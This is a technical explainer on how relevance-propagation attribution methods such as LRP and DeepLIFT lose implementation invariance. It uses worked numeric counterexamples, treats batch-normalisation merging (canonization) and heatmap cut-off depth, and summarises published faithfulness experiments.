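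LRP and DeepLIFT put ratios of finite changes in place of slopes and then combine them in the same way. Sundararajan and colleagues explain the loss of invariance by saying that the chain rule fails for such ratios in general. The formula they print to show this is not a good illustration, though. It has one quantity feeding the next in a single line, and there the rule does hold, because the change in $h$ cancels:

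$$\frac{\Delta y}{\Delta h}\cdot\frac{\Delta h}{\Delta x}=\frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}.$$

The rule fails when two inputs meet in one neuron. The slope with respect to $x_1$ is measured with $x_2$ held fixed, however the network is wired. But a ratio at a neuron compares the neuron's value before and after *all* of its inputs have changed, and the wiring determines which inputs those are. Conservation does not fix this, because with two inputs, infinitely many pairs of shares add up to the total change in output. It gives a unique answer when the network has one input, since that input must receive the whole change.

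### A detour that cancels out

The smallest example has two hidden neurons, $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_2$, and an output $y = h_1 - h_2$, with no activation functions or biases. The two copies of $x_2$ cancel, so $y = x_1$ for every input. At $x = (2, 1)$, the hidden values are 3 and 1 and the output is 2.

Merging the network into one layer gives $y = x_1$, with a weight of zero on $x_2$. LRP-0, the positive-only rule and the gamma rule then all produce the scores $(2, 0)$.

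When the two layers are kept separate, LRP-0 assigns 3 to $h_1$ and −1 to $h_2$. The 3 splits into 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, and the −1 goes entirely to $x_2$, so the result is again $(2, 0)$. The positive-only rule instead assigns all the relevance, 2, to $h_1$ and none to $h_2$. Since $x_1$ supplies two thirds of $h_1$ and $x_2$ one third, the inputs receive $(1.33, 0.67)$. This gives $x_2$ a third of the relevance even though it has no effect on the output and both layers conserve relevance.

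The gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$ falls in between, giving 2.4 to $h_1$ and −0.4 to $h_2$. Of the 2.4, 1.6 goes to $x_1$ and 0.8 to $x_2$. The −0.4 all goes to $x_2$, which lowers its score to 0.4.

The error can be arbitrarily large. If $h_1 = x_1 + 98x_2$ and $h_2 = 98x_2$, the output is still $x_1$, but $x_2$ now accounts for 98 of the 100 units in $h_1$ and receives nearly all the relevance.

| Rule | One layer | Two layers | Two layers, with $98x_2$ |
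|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| LRP-epsilon, constant 0.5 | (1.6, 0) | (1.37, 0.15) | (1.59, 0.01) |
| Gamma, with gamma 1 | (2, 0) | (1.6, 0.4) | (0.08, 1.92) |
| Positive-only | (2, 0) | (1.33, 0.67) | (0.04, 1.96) |

The input $x_2$ reaches the output along two paths, one with weight $1 \times 1$ and the other with weight $1 \times (-1)$. Merging the layers sums these weights to zero before any rule is applied. If the layers stay separate, the positive-only rule discards the negative path at the top layer, so the positive path is no longer cancelled. This happens because the positive part of a matrix product can differ from the product of the matrices' positive parts. The two are equal when no weights are negative, so regrouping such layers doesn't change the scores under this kind of rule.

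Training is unlikely to produce a pair of neurons as wasteful as these, but an input's positive and negative paths can partly cancel without anyone designing the network that way.

Sundararajan and colleagues have a separate axiom that a variable must always get a score of zero if the function does not depend on it. The positive-only rule satisfies this axiom on the merged network but violates it on the split one.

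### A constant in two places

The better-known counterexample comes from the appendix of the 2017 paper. It consists of two small ReLU networks:

$$f = \max\big(0,\ \max(0,x_1) - 1 - \max(0,x_2)\big)$$

$$g = \max\big(0,\ \max(0,x_1-1) - \max(0,x_2)\big)$$

The networks $f$ and $g$ differ only in where they subtract the constant 1. In $f$, the output neuron subtracts it after receiving both inputs, while in $g$ an earlier neuron subtracts it from $x_1$ alone. The two formulas are the same sum if $x_1$ is at least 1, and both networks output zero if $x_1$ is below 1. They are therefore functionally equivalent, and at $x = (3, 1)$ both output 1.

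Sundararajan and colleagues report that integrated gradients gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for both networks, while DeepLIFT and LRP each give $(1.5, -0.5)$ for $f$ and $(2, -1)$ for $g$. A reader can reproduce all of these numbers by hand.

For DeepLIFT, with a reference of $(0, 0)$, the output neuron's total in $f$ rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1. The ratio of the output change to the total change is 1/2. It applies to both inputs, so their contributions of 3 and −1 become scores of 1.5 and −0.5. In $g$, the neuron that computes $\max(0, x_1 - 1)$ has a total that rises from −1 to 2 and an output that rises from 0 to 2. Its ratio of 2/3 applies only to $x_1$, which gets a score of 2. The output neuron in $g$ has a ratio of 1, so $x_2$ keeps its full −1. The threshold shrinks the scores of both inputs in $f$ but only the score of $x_1$ in $g$, because the two networks are wired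 differently.

The disagreement also depends on the reference. With a reference of $(2, 0.5)$, every neuron is on before and after the change, so all the ratios are 1 and DeepLIFT gives $(1, -0.5)$ for both networks. As the changes shrink, the ratios approach slopes. In a related result, Sarpong and Commey state that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and integrated gradients coincide for restricted architectures in the limit of small input changes, but that this equivalence fails for additions, concatenations, attention and group normalisation (a layer that rescales groups of channels using their own statistics).

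The LRP scores depend on how the bias is treated. LRP gives the published scores if the bias is left out of the denominator, so that all the relevance is divided among the inputs. In $f$, the contributions to the output neuron are then 3 and −1, which add up to 2, so a relevance of 1 splits into 1.5 and −0.5. In $g$, the contributions are 2 and −1, which add up to 1, so the relevances are also 2 and −1. The earlier neuron then passes its relevance of 2 on to $x_1$.

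Suppose instead that the bias counts as a contribution and keeps its share of the relevance, as in the LRP-epsilon formula that Ancona and colleagues use. In $f$, the contributions are 3 and −1 from the inputs and −1 from the bias. They add up to the relevance of 1, so the inputs get $(3, -1)$. In $g$, the earlier neuron has a relevance of 2, with contributions of 3 from $x_1$ and −1 from the bias. It passes 3 to $x_1$, and the inputs again get $(3, -1)$. The published pair of networks is therefore not a counterexample to LRP-0 when the biases keep their share.

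A third option is to spread the bias evenly over a neuron's inputs, as Bach and colleagues did in one example. This gives $(2.5, -1.5)$ for $f$, and $(2, -1)$ for $g$ if the earlier neuron's only input is $x_1$. But if that neuron is in a fully connected layer and also has a zero-weight connection to $x_2$, half the bias goes to $x_2$ and the scores for $g$ become $(2.5, -1.5)$, even though that connection has no effect on the output.

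| Method | Network $f$ | Network $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule, reference (0, 0) | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP-0, bias left out | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP-0, bias kept | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Gamma, with gamma 1, bias kept | (1.5, −0.25) | (1.6, −0.33) |
| Positive-only | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

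The positive-only rule happens to give the same scores for both networks here, because no neuron in either one has more than one positive contribution. The gamma rule gives different scores for the two networks even with the biases kept.

Integrated gradients is one of what Sundararajan and colleagues call path methods, which add up the slopes along a path from the baseline to the input. All path methods are implementation invariant, but different paths can give different scores. Raising $x_1$ from 0 to 3 and then $x_2$ from 0 to 1 takes the output from 0 to 2 and back to 1, which gives $(2, -1)$. Raising $x_2$ first gives $(1, 0)$. The straight line gives $(1.5, -0.5)$, and it is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Each of DeepLIFT's two answers is therefore one that some invariant method would give. The axiom rules out methods in which the position of a constant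 determines which answer they give.

### Why LRP-0 is protected

LRP-0 agreed with gradient times input in every example above, as long as the biases kept their shares. This is the equality that Ancona and colleagues proved for ReLU networks, and the reason for it takes only a few lines. Let $c_j = R_j / a_j$ be the relevance of neuron $j$ per unit of its activation. If the neuron is on, its activation $a_j$ equals its total, including the bias, and that total is the denominator of the LRP-0 rule. So the rule becomes

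$$R_i = \sum_{j\ \text{on}} \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{a_j}\,R_j = a_i \sum_{j\ \text{on}} w_{ij}\,c_j, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad c_i = \sum_{j\ \text{on}} w_{ij}\,c_j .$$

The activations no longer appear, and the remaining formula is the one backpropagation uses to compute slopes. Both calculations start from 1, because the score's relevance divided by the score is 1, as is the slope of the score with respect to itself. At the inputs, $c_i$ is the slope of the score and $R_i$ is that slope times $x_i$. Two equivalent networks have the same slopes, so LRP-0 must give them the same relevance scores. The networks only need to agree in a small neighbourhood of the input, because a slope depends only on the function's values there.

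Without the bias, the denominator is $a_j - b_j$, and each neuron contributes an extra factor of $a_j/(a_j - b_j)$. This factor is 1/2 for the output neuron of $f$ and 2/3 for the earlier neuron of $g$. These values equal DeepLIFT's ratios, which is why the two methods give the same error.

The protection holds only if the stabilising constant is negligible, as the LRP-epsilon row in the earlier table shows. It covers max pooling if the neuron with the largest value receives all the relevance, but not if the neurons in the window share it. The protected scores also do not add up to the output. In both $f$ and $g$, the inputs receive 2 in total and the output is 1, with the biases accounting for the remaining −1.

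The scores also describe only first-order effects. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) restates the ReLU result in terms of a Taylor expansion, where each input receives only its own first-order term and nothing from the terms in which several inputs act together.

LRP-0 is the rule least affected by rewriting the network, but in a test on VGG-16 it was the most sensitive to small changes in the image. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) report this test in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, where they treat each bias as an extra input fixed at 1 so that it can hold relevance of its own. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the image changed the LRP-0 heatmap by 1.5%, against 0.06% to 0.11% for the other rules. They had already proved that LRP-0 jumps when an isolated ReLU switches on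 or off, while the positive-only rule changes continuously there.

Gibaru and Nyiri also ran LRP-0 on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer image classifier that does not use ReLU, where it no longer equals gradient times input. The general guarantee does not hold for such a network. However, merging two adjacent linear layers still leaves LRP-0 unchanged in any network, provided that the biases keep their shares. This is because the derivation above never uses the activation function when it passes from one linear layer directly to another.

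### One maximum, three networks

Rules that treat positive and negative contributions differently lack this protection, and can give different scores for two ways of writing the same function, even one as simple as a maximum. For non-negative inputs, $\max(x_1, x_2)$ can be written as $x_1 + \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$ or as $x_2 + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. At $x = (3, 1)$, both forms give 3.

In the version that starts from $x_1$, the ReLU is off and $x_1$ gets everything, so the scores are $(3, 0)$. In the version that starts from $x_2$, the output is $1 + 2$. The positive-only rule sends 1 directly to $x_2$ and 2 to the ReLU, which passes all of it to $x_1$, giving $(2, 1)$. LRP-0 gives $(3, 0)$ in both versions, because in the second the ReLU passes 3 to $x_1$ and −1 to $x_2$, and the −1 cancels the 1 that $x_2$ received directly.

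The two positive-only answers are familiar from cost-sharing. If $x_1$ joins first, it adds 3 and $x_2$ adds nothing. If $x_2$ joins first, it adds 1 and $x_1$ adds 2. Choosing how to write the maximum amounts to choosing this order. A network that computes both versions and averages them gives $(2.5, 0.5)$ under the positive-only rule, which is the Shapley-Shubik answer. This regrouping moves the scores from one defensible division to another, whereas the one in the example with $98x_2$ moved them to a division that nobody would defend. We cannot tell which of these has happened just from knowing that a rule lacks implementation invariance.

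Deleting a ReLU can change the scores even if that ReLU never changes its input. Two older methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, send a signal back through a ReLU only if the signal is positive. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that both methods therefore give $x_2$ a score of zero at every input to network $f$, although raising $x_2$ can lower the output. If $x_2$ is a pixel value that is never negative, the ReLU applied to it can be deleted without changing any output, but $x_2$ then gets a negative score at $(3, 1)$.

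Idle ReLUs and cancelling detours are artificial examples, but real image networks contain many pairs of adjacent linear steps that software may or may not merge. In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2023) name batch normalisation as a component that leads many explanation methods to break implementation invariance in practice.

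## What happens when batch normalisation is merged into a convolution?

Batch normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network within a moderate range, which makes training faster and more stable. It works on one channel at a time, a channel being the set of outputs that one kernel produces across the image. During training, the layer subtracts the channel's mean over the current batch of images, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. The result for one image therefore depends on which other images are in the batch. After training, the layer uses a stored mean $m$ and variance $v$ instead. With learned scale $g$ and learned shift $h$, it computes

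$$\text{BN}(u) = g\,\frac{u-m}{\sqrt{v+\epsilon}} + h = s\,u + t, \qquad s=\frac{g}{\sqrt{v+\epsilon}}, \quad t = h - s\,m,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For each channel, $s$ and $t$ are now fixed numbers, so the layer is affine. With a stored mean of 3, a variance of 4, a learned scale of 4 and a learned shift of 3, for example, it computes $2u - 3$.

A convolution is affine too, and two affine steps in a row make one affine step. Engineers often merge the pair to save time, as in the video-compression network of *Accelerating HEVC Intra Partitioning via a CNN-Hierarchical Attention Transformer Hybrid* (2026). The deployed copy of a network may therefore be merged while the copy saved after training is not, and a propagation method can give the two copies different heatmaps for the same photograph.

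Merging is the main example of canonization, which Pahde and colleagues define as any rewriting that keeps the network's function but removes the components that cause problems for the explanation method.

### The merged weights and bias

VGG and ResNet networks put the convolution first, as does EfficientNet, another family of image classifiers. If the convolution has weights $w$ and bias $b$, the pair computes

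$$s\,(w\cdot x + b) + t = (s\,w)\cdot x + (s\,b + t).$$

Merging multiplies every weight by $s$ and replaces the bias with $sb+t$. If the normalisation comes first, each input channel $i$ has its own $s_i$ and $t_i$, and the pair computes

$$\sum_i w_i\,(s_i x_i + t_i) + b = \sum_i (w_i s_i)\,x_i + \Big(b + \sum_i w_i t_i\Big).$$

Each weight now takes the scale of the channel it reads from, and the bias collects all the shifts.

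Instead of being merged, the normalisation can be treated as a separate part with its own rule, or bypassed by passing the relevance of its output to its input unchanged. Guillemot and colleagues report that some earlier work on LRP bypassed it, and they use this approach as their baseline.

The neuron from the earlier sections has contributions of 3 and −1, which total 2. If it is followed by the normalisation $2u-3$, the output is 1. If we bypass the normalisation, LRP-0 divides a relevance of 1 into 1.5 and −0.5. In the merged layer, the inputs contribute 6 and −2 and the bias contributes −3, so the inputs get 6 and −2 if the bias keeps its share. Treating the normalisation as a separate part gives the same answer, because it keeps −3 for the shift and passes 4 to the neuron, which divides it into 6 and −2.

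The last two treatments agree because regrouping the arithmetic does not change the LRP-0 result when biases keep their shares of the relevance. This does not apply to bypassing, because bypassing ignores the shift instead of regrouping the arithmetic.

If we leave the biases out of the denominator, all three treatments give 1.5 and −0.5, because the scale multiplies every contribution equally and cancels from the proportions. The positive-only and gamma rules also give the same result whether or not we merge, provided the scale is positive and the biases get no share. So when the convolution comes first, disagreements under these rules come from the shift or from a negative scale.

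When the normalisation comes first, bypassing it can give different shares from merging it, even with positive scales and no biases in the denominator. Suppose two neurons output 0 and 4, the normalisation subtracts 2 from each, and the next layer has weights of −1 and 1. The normalised values are −2 and 2, so each contributes 2 to an output of 4, and bypassing the normalisation gives each neuron a relevance of 2. In the merged layer, the shifts cancel and the output is $-x_1+x_2$, so the shares are 0 and 4.

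Bypassing thus gives half the relevance to the first neuron, even though it was off. This makes some sense, because the neuron was 2 below its usual level and its negative weight turned that into a higher output. DeepLIFT would also give 2 and 2 if its reference were the stored means. The bypassed heatmap explains a departure from the training average and the merged one explains a departure from zero, but readers can't tell from a heatmap alone which comparison it uses.

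### When the scale is negative

Training can make the learned scale negative. For example, if a neuron computes $u = 2x_1 - x_2$ and is followed by a scale of −1 with no shift, then at $x=(1,3)$ we have $u=-1$ and the output is 1. The merged layer computes $-2x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ contributes −2 and $x_2$ contributes 3.

Under the positive-only rule, bypassing gives all the relevance to $x_1$, because only $x_1$ contributes positively to $u$. Merging gives it all to $x_2$, because only $x_2$ contributes positively to the output.

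| Rule | Normalisation bypassed | Normalisation merged |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (−2, 3) | (−2, 3) |
| Positive-only | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Alpha-2-beta-1 | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) |
| Gamma, with gamma 1 | (4, −3) | (−0.5, 1.5) |

The bypassed version is wrong here under every rule except LRP-0, because it gives $x_1$ positive relevance even though raising $x_1$ lowers the output. The sign-dependent rules credit inputs that raise $u$, but the scale is negative, so those inputs lower the output. Making the normalisation a separate part does not fix the positive-only rule. The normalisation's single contribution, $-1\times u = 1$, is positive, so the rule passes all the relevance to $u$ and then to $x_1$.

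If both contributions to $u$ were negative, the bypassed positive-only rule would have no positive contributions to share the relevance among, even though the output would be strongly positive. The gamma rule is also undefined at $\gamma=0.5$, where the bypassed contributions become 3 and −3 and the denominator is zero. As $\gamma$ rises past 0.5, the share of $x_1$ jumps from large and negative to large and positive.

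The sign of the scale matters much more to these rules than its size. In *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) study how averages of heatmaps converge, for instance over several altered copies of an image. They find that the constants governing convergence depend on the size of the weights for gradients and LRP-epsilon, but not for the alpha-beta rule. This fits the arithmetic of a single merged layer, where doubling every weight leaves the alpha-beta shares unchanged but halves a fixed epsilon relative to the neuron's total.

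### Padding makes the bias vary

The formula for normalisation followed by convolution fails at the edges of the image if the convolution pads its input with zeros, because the network adds the zeros after normalising and they never receive the shift. A kernel in the middle of the image covers only shifted values, but one in a corner covers mostly zeros.

Pahde and colleagues illustrate this with a 3×3 image, a normalisation that adds 1 to every pixel, one ring of zeros, and a 2×2 kernel whose weights are all 1. The output has 4×4 positions. The merged layer needs a bias of 1 in the corners, 2 along the rest of each edge and 4 in the middle, which is the number of real pixels under the kernel at each position. An ordinary convolutional layer stores one bias per output channel and cannot hold such a map, so the software has to add it separately. To compute the map, Pahde and colleagues fill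 an image with the shift $t$ and run it through the original convolution. The map does not depend on the photograph, so one computation is enough. (Writing the convolution out as a matrix would also work, since every row can then have its own bias.)

We can also merge the layers by padding the unnormalised image with −1 instead of 0. The normalisation would turn this border into zeros, so a single bias of 4 works everywhere. The outputs are identical, but the relevance shares may differ. At the top left corner, the kernel covers one real pixel, whose value is 1, and the output is 2. With the varying bias, 1 comes from the pixel and 1 from the bias. With the altered border, 1 comes from the pixel, −3 from the border and 4 from the bias. If we apply the positive-only rule and let the bias keep its share, the pixel gets half the relevance in the first version and a fifth in the second. Saying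 that a network "was canonized" therefore doesn't fully specify how relevance is shared, at least near the edges.

### DenseNet and the thresholded ReLU

A DenseNet is an image classifier in which each block of layers passes its output to all later blocks. A block joins the outputs it receives, normalises them, then applies a ReLU and a convolution. The normalisation cannot merge into the convolutions before it, because they also feed other blocks, which normalise the same values differently. Nor can it merge into the next convolution while the ReLU is between them.

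Pahde and colleagues solve this by swapping the normalisation and the ReLU. For a positive scale,

$$\max(0,\ s\,x+t) = s\,\max(x, z) + t, \qquad z = -\frac{t}{s}.$$

The number $z$ is the input at which the normalised value crosses zero. The new activation, a thresholded ReLU, outputs $x$ when $x$ is above $z$ and outputs $z$ otherwise. With the normalisation $2x-3$, the threshold $z$ is 1.5. At $x=4$ both sides of the equation give 5, and at $x=1$ both give 0. The normalisation now comes directly before the convolution, so the two can be merged using the second formula above.

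For a negative scale, the activation must keep $x$ below the threshold, so the maximum becomes a minimum. The paper gives the condition as $x<-z$, which appears to be a mistake for $x<z$. For example, with the normalisation $2-x$, the threshold is 2, and the printed condition would make the output 0 instead of 2 at $x=0$.

The swap preserves every output of the network but changes how relevance is assigned. An ordinary ReLU that is off outputs zero and so receives no relevance. The thresholded ReLU in the example outputs 1.5 when it is off. If the next weight is 1, it contributes 3 to the merged convolution, and the bias contains a −3 that cancels this. The proportional rule therefore assigns relevance to the neuron even though it is off. LRP normally passes relevance through the activation unchanged, in which case it reaches the neuron's inputs. LRP-0 then no longer equals gradient times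 input, because the slope of the thresholded ReLU is zero when it is off. Discarding the relevance of thresholded neurons that are off would restore the equality.

Sometimes merging should change only some of a layer's weights. The Relation Network, a model that answers questions about pictures, normalises its image features but not its text. The next layer takes 180 inputs: 24 features from each of two places in the image, two coordinates for each place, and 128 numbers that encode the question. Pahde and colleagues rescale only the 48 columns of weights that read image features and leave the other 132 unchanged.

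### Early comparisons by eye

Guillemot and colleagues credit Hui and Binder (2019) with the first study of LRP and batch normalisation. Hui and Binder tested different LRP rules for the normalisation layer on three image classifiers, MobileNet, ResNet and DenseNet, and proposed a new rule that worked better across architectures. Their approach still treats the normalisation as a separate part, so it changes the rule for that part without changing how the network is decomposed.

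Guillemot and colleagues compared merging with bypassing in 2020, using the positive-only rule in the hidden layers and the box rule for the pixels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, merging made little difference to a convolutional network, apart from reducing the red inside loops such as those of 0 and 9. On CIFAR-10, with a network that had seven convolutional layers and 94% test accuracy, merging made the object stand out more from its surroundings, especially against busy backgrounds. It improved the poor heatmaps that bypassing gave for a frog, a horse and a deer, though they were still imperfect. A later version of the paper adds VGG-16 on ImageNet, where merging mostly removed the colour that bypassing often put on the background or neighbouring objects.

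Fully connected networks with batch normalisation gave unusable heatmaps on MNIST either way, highlighting the whole centre of the image whatever the digit. The networks were still 97% and 98% accurate, and a similar network without normalisation produced sensible heatmaps. Guillemot and colleagues suspect this is partly because the digits are always centred, but they did not test it.

All these judgements came from looking at the contrast between object and background. That is a weak standard because a network may rely on the background, and a heatmap that shows this would look worse. Guillemot and colleagues themselves ask for a numerical measure. In *Measurably Stronger Explanation Reliability Via Model Canonization*, Motzkus, Weber and Lapuschkin (2022) measured the effect numerically on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 and concluded that merging benefits rule-based explanations on both.

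### Gains and reversals

Pahde and colleagues ran the broadest test, which first appeared in 2022 and was published in 2023. They explained trained versions of VGG-16, ResNet-18, EfficientNet-B0 and DenseNet-121 with and without merging, using up to 640 ImageNet pictures from each of 50 random categories. They compared three methods. Excitation Backprop applies the positive-only rule throughout the network. The other two use LRP-epsilon in the fully connected layers and either the alpha-2-beta-1 rule or the positive-only rule in the convolutions.

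Faithfulness was measured by blurring regions of each picture, starting with the most relevant, and averaging the fall in the score. A larger fall suggests that the heatmap found regions the network used.

| Network | Excitation Backprop | Alpha-2-beta-1 with epsilon | Positive-only with epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.36 → 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.30 → 0.30 |
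| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.28 → 0.30 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.26 → 0.33 |

The first number in each cell is the score without merging, and the second is the score with merging. Merging doubled the faithfulness of Excitation Backprop on DenseNet-121 and made no difference on ResNet-18. On EfficientNet-B0, merging lowered the score of the alpha-2-beta-1 method by almost a third.

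Both extremes also appear on two other photo collections, Pascal VOC and MS COCO, so they are unlikely to be due to the particular 50 categories used. The DenseNet-121 score rose from 0.11 to 0.25 on Pascal VOC and from 0.13 to 0.29 on MS COCO. The EfficientNet-B0 score fell from 0.18 to 0.11 on Pascal VOC and from 0.21 to 0.11 on MS COCO.

On DenseNet-121, merging also made the Excitation Backprop heatmaps steadier. A measure of how much they change in response to small changes in the picture fell from 0.57 to 0.17. The share of relevance inside the labelled box around the object rose from 0.53 to 0.73. Without merging, many of the heatmaps concentrated on small groups of pixels that had little effect on the network's output. These heatmaps scored well for sparseness, which Pahde and colleagues treat as desirable, but badly for faithfulness.

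Pahde and colleagues attribute the EfficientNet reversal to the alpha-2-beta-1 rule, which they consider a poor choice for that network. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2026), the later version of the convergence paper, offers some support. It tested three networks, including a newer EfficientNet, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, and faithfulness worsened when beta was too high. But the rule cannot fully explain the reversal, because it is a poor choice only in combination with the merged cut. On EfficientNet-B0, the alpha-2-beta-1 method had the best faithfulness of the three methods before merging and the worst after.

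The measures of location are less consistent. Pahde and colleagues report a general improvement with one exception, the alpha-2-beta-1 method on EfficientNet-B0, but their results also show that the share of relevance inside the box fell from 0.79 to 0.72 for Excitation Backprop on the same network. On Pascal VOC, where objects are less often in the centre, the same measure rose from 0.26 to 0.37. Merging also tended to make the heatmaps for different categories more alike, which Pahde and colleagues attribute to the heatmaps highlighting the main object more, whichever category they explain.

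The Relation Network answered questions about objects in computer-generated scenes, and masks marked the objects needed for each answer. On complex questions, merging raised the share of relevance on those objects from 0.79 to 0.86 for an LRP method with the box rule at the pixels and the positive-only rule everywhere else, but lowered it from 0.82 to 0.77 for Excitation Backprop. The rules of these two methods differ only in the first layer, so a small difference in the rules can determine whether merging helps.

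These experiments score the quality of heatmaps, but the scores don't show how much the merged and unmerged heatmaps of the same picture differ. On ResNet-18, the faithfulness of the alpha-2-beta-1 method stayed at 0.32, but its sparseness rose from 0.67 to 0.76, so the heatmaps did change. A direct comparison could measure, for example, the correlation between the two heatmaps for each picture. The recent work by Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan concerns the rules, not merging, so the 2023 results remain the most detailed evidence on this question.

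### Merging changes the best rule

Pahde and colleagues also tested whether the best gamma depends on the cut. They divided VGG-13, a smaller relative of VGG-16, into four groups of layers: the first three convolutions, the next four, the last three, and the fully connected layers. Each group could have a gamma of 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 10. That makes $6^4 = 1{,}296$ combinations, or 2,592 counting each with and without merging.

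Gamma in the first three convolutions most affected how steady the heatmaps were, while gamma in the fully connected layers most affected how much they differed between categories. High values in the early convolutions gave less noisy heatmaps and did well on faithfulness, location and sparseness. But the gamma that gave the best faithfulness in those early layers depended strongly on whether the network had been merged, so tuning the rules on an unmerged network and then merging it may result in a poor setting. Pahde and colleagues add that merging only some of the layers is also possible, which would enlarge the search further.

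## Does it matter how large the parts are and where the propagation stops?

Merging a normalisation layer into a convolution joins two neighbouring steps, but a part can also be a whole block or even an entire ReLU network, which acts as a single affine map around a given input. Relevance propagation can also stop before it reaches the input. These choices do little harm if the coarse scores are sums of the fine ones, because the heatmap only loses detail. But changing the size of the parts can also move relevance from one input to another.

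### Stopping before the pixels

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016) introduced the *cut-off point* in *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*. Above this point, relevance propagates by the usual rules. Below it, the method ignores the weights and activations and spreads each neuron's relevance evenly over its receptive field, the patch of pixels that can affect it.

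The flat rule splits a neuron's relevance evenly among its inputs. The neuron from the earlier sections, with contributions of 3 and −1 and a relevance of 2, would give each input 1. The rule conserves relevance, but it gives every input the same sign and assigns a share even to an input of zero. It is useless in a fully connected layer, where every neuron takes the whole image as input, because the heatmap comes out uniform. Bach and colleagues suggest that the w-squared rule might work there.

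Even when we split relevance equally among inputs, the result depends on the size of the parts. Suppose two convolutions run along a row of pixels, and each neuron takes input from three neighbours in the layer below. A neuron at the top then depends on five pixels. If its relevance is 9 and we treat both convolutions as one part, each pixel gets 1.8. If we treat each layer as a separate part, the middle layer's three neurons get 3 each, and the pixels get 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, because more paths lead to the centre.

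Bach and colleagues compared heatmaps with and without a cut-off on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 20 object categories. They used a convolutional network and a Fisher Vector classifier, an older design that summarises hand-designed descriptions of many small image patches. The network had a higher mean average precision, 72.1% against 60.0%.

Earlier work on the Fisher Vector classifier needed a cut-off because each description mixes all the pixels in its patch. Bach and colleagues moved the cut-off lower by using the 4×4 grid into which each description divides its patch. They spread relevance within each of the 16 cells instead of over the whole patch.

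The coarse heatmaps showed which region each classifier relied on, usually most of the object, and the fine heatmaps showed which details it used. For "chair", the fine heatmap showed that the Fisher Vector classifier mostly used the structure of the chair itself, which was hard to see in the coarse one. On a photograph of a dog in snow, the same classifier responded to black pebbles that looked like eyes, while the network responded to an arrangement that looked like a face.

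The evidence is only visual, as Bach and colleagues did not test whether removing the pebbles would lower the score, or whether either resolution predicted the classifiers' behaviour better. Their comparison shows that the cut-off changes what a reader can learn from a heatmap, but it does not show which setting is more accurate.

A cut-off can also make different networks easier to compare. *Understanding and Comparing Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification* (Lapuschkin, Müller and colleagues, 2017) explains four networks that predict age and gender from faces. The kernels in their lowest layers ranged from 2 to 11 pixels across, which would have given the heatmaps different levels of detail. The paper therefore spreads relevance evenly in some of the lower layers to make the heatmaps comparable. This removes differences caused by kernel size, but it also hides any real difference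 in how the networks use fine texture.

In language models, where to stop depends on what counts as an input. A transformer, the type of network behind most of these models, reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a list of numbers. Some transformers add a second list that encodes the token's position. LRP-0 divides the relevance between the two lists, as it does at a skip connection. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier LRP methods for transformers ignored the position's share, so conservation failed at the last step.

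They treat positions as inputs too. In models such as LLaMA 3, which apply positional information inside every attention layer, they collect positional relevance separately at each layer. Their method outperformed AttnLRP, an earlier version of LRP for transformers, on both text and images. However, each token's final score adds up only the positive shares, so the heatmap need not sum to the output either.

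### The same score at every depth

Stopping early does not have to mean spreading relevance evenly. We can also read off the relevance of the hidden neurons and leave it there. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, shows that a ReLU network with $L$ layers has $L+1$ complete decompositions of the same score, one for each depth $l$ from 0 (the input) to $L$ (the output):

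$$f=\sum_i a_i^{(l)}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i^{(l)}}+\sum_{l'>l}\ \sum_j b_j^{(l')}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j^{(l')}} .$$

The first sum multiplies each activation at depth $l$ by the slope of the score with respect to it. The second does the same for every bias above that depth. Biases further down have no separate terms because the activations already include their effects.

The two-layer network $g=\max\big(0,\max(0,x_1-1)-\max(0,x_2)\big)$ from the section on regrouping outputs 1 at $x=(3,1)$, and it has three such decompositions.

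| Depth | Activation terms | Bias terms above | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 3 and −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Hidden neurons | 2 and −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At the hidden layer, the first neuron's term is 2 instead of 3 because the bias has already lowered the neuron's activation. All three rows are correct. LRP-0 also gives these rows if the biases keep their shares of the relevance, so they come from one propagation stopped at different points.

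Grabska-Barwińska illustrates this with a photograph of a gazelle, to which VGG-16 gave a "gazelle" score of 23.7. At most depths, both the activation terms and the bias terms were concentrated on the animal, but the bias terms of the last convolutional layer were strongest around the edges of the picture, which she considers an artefact.

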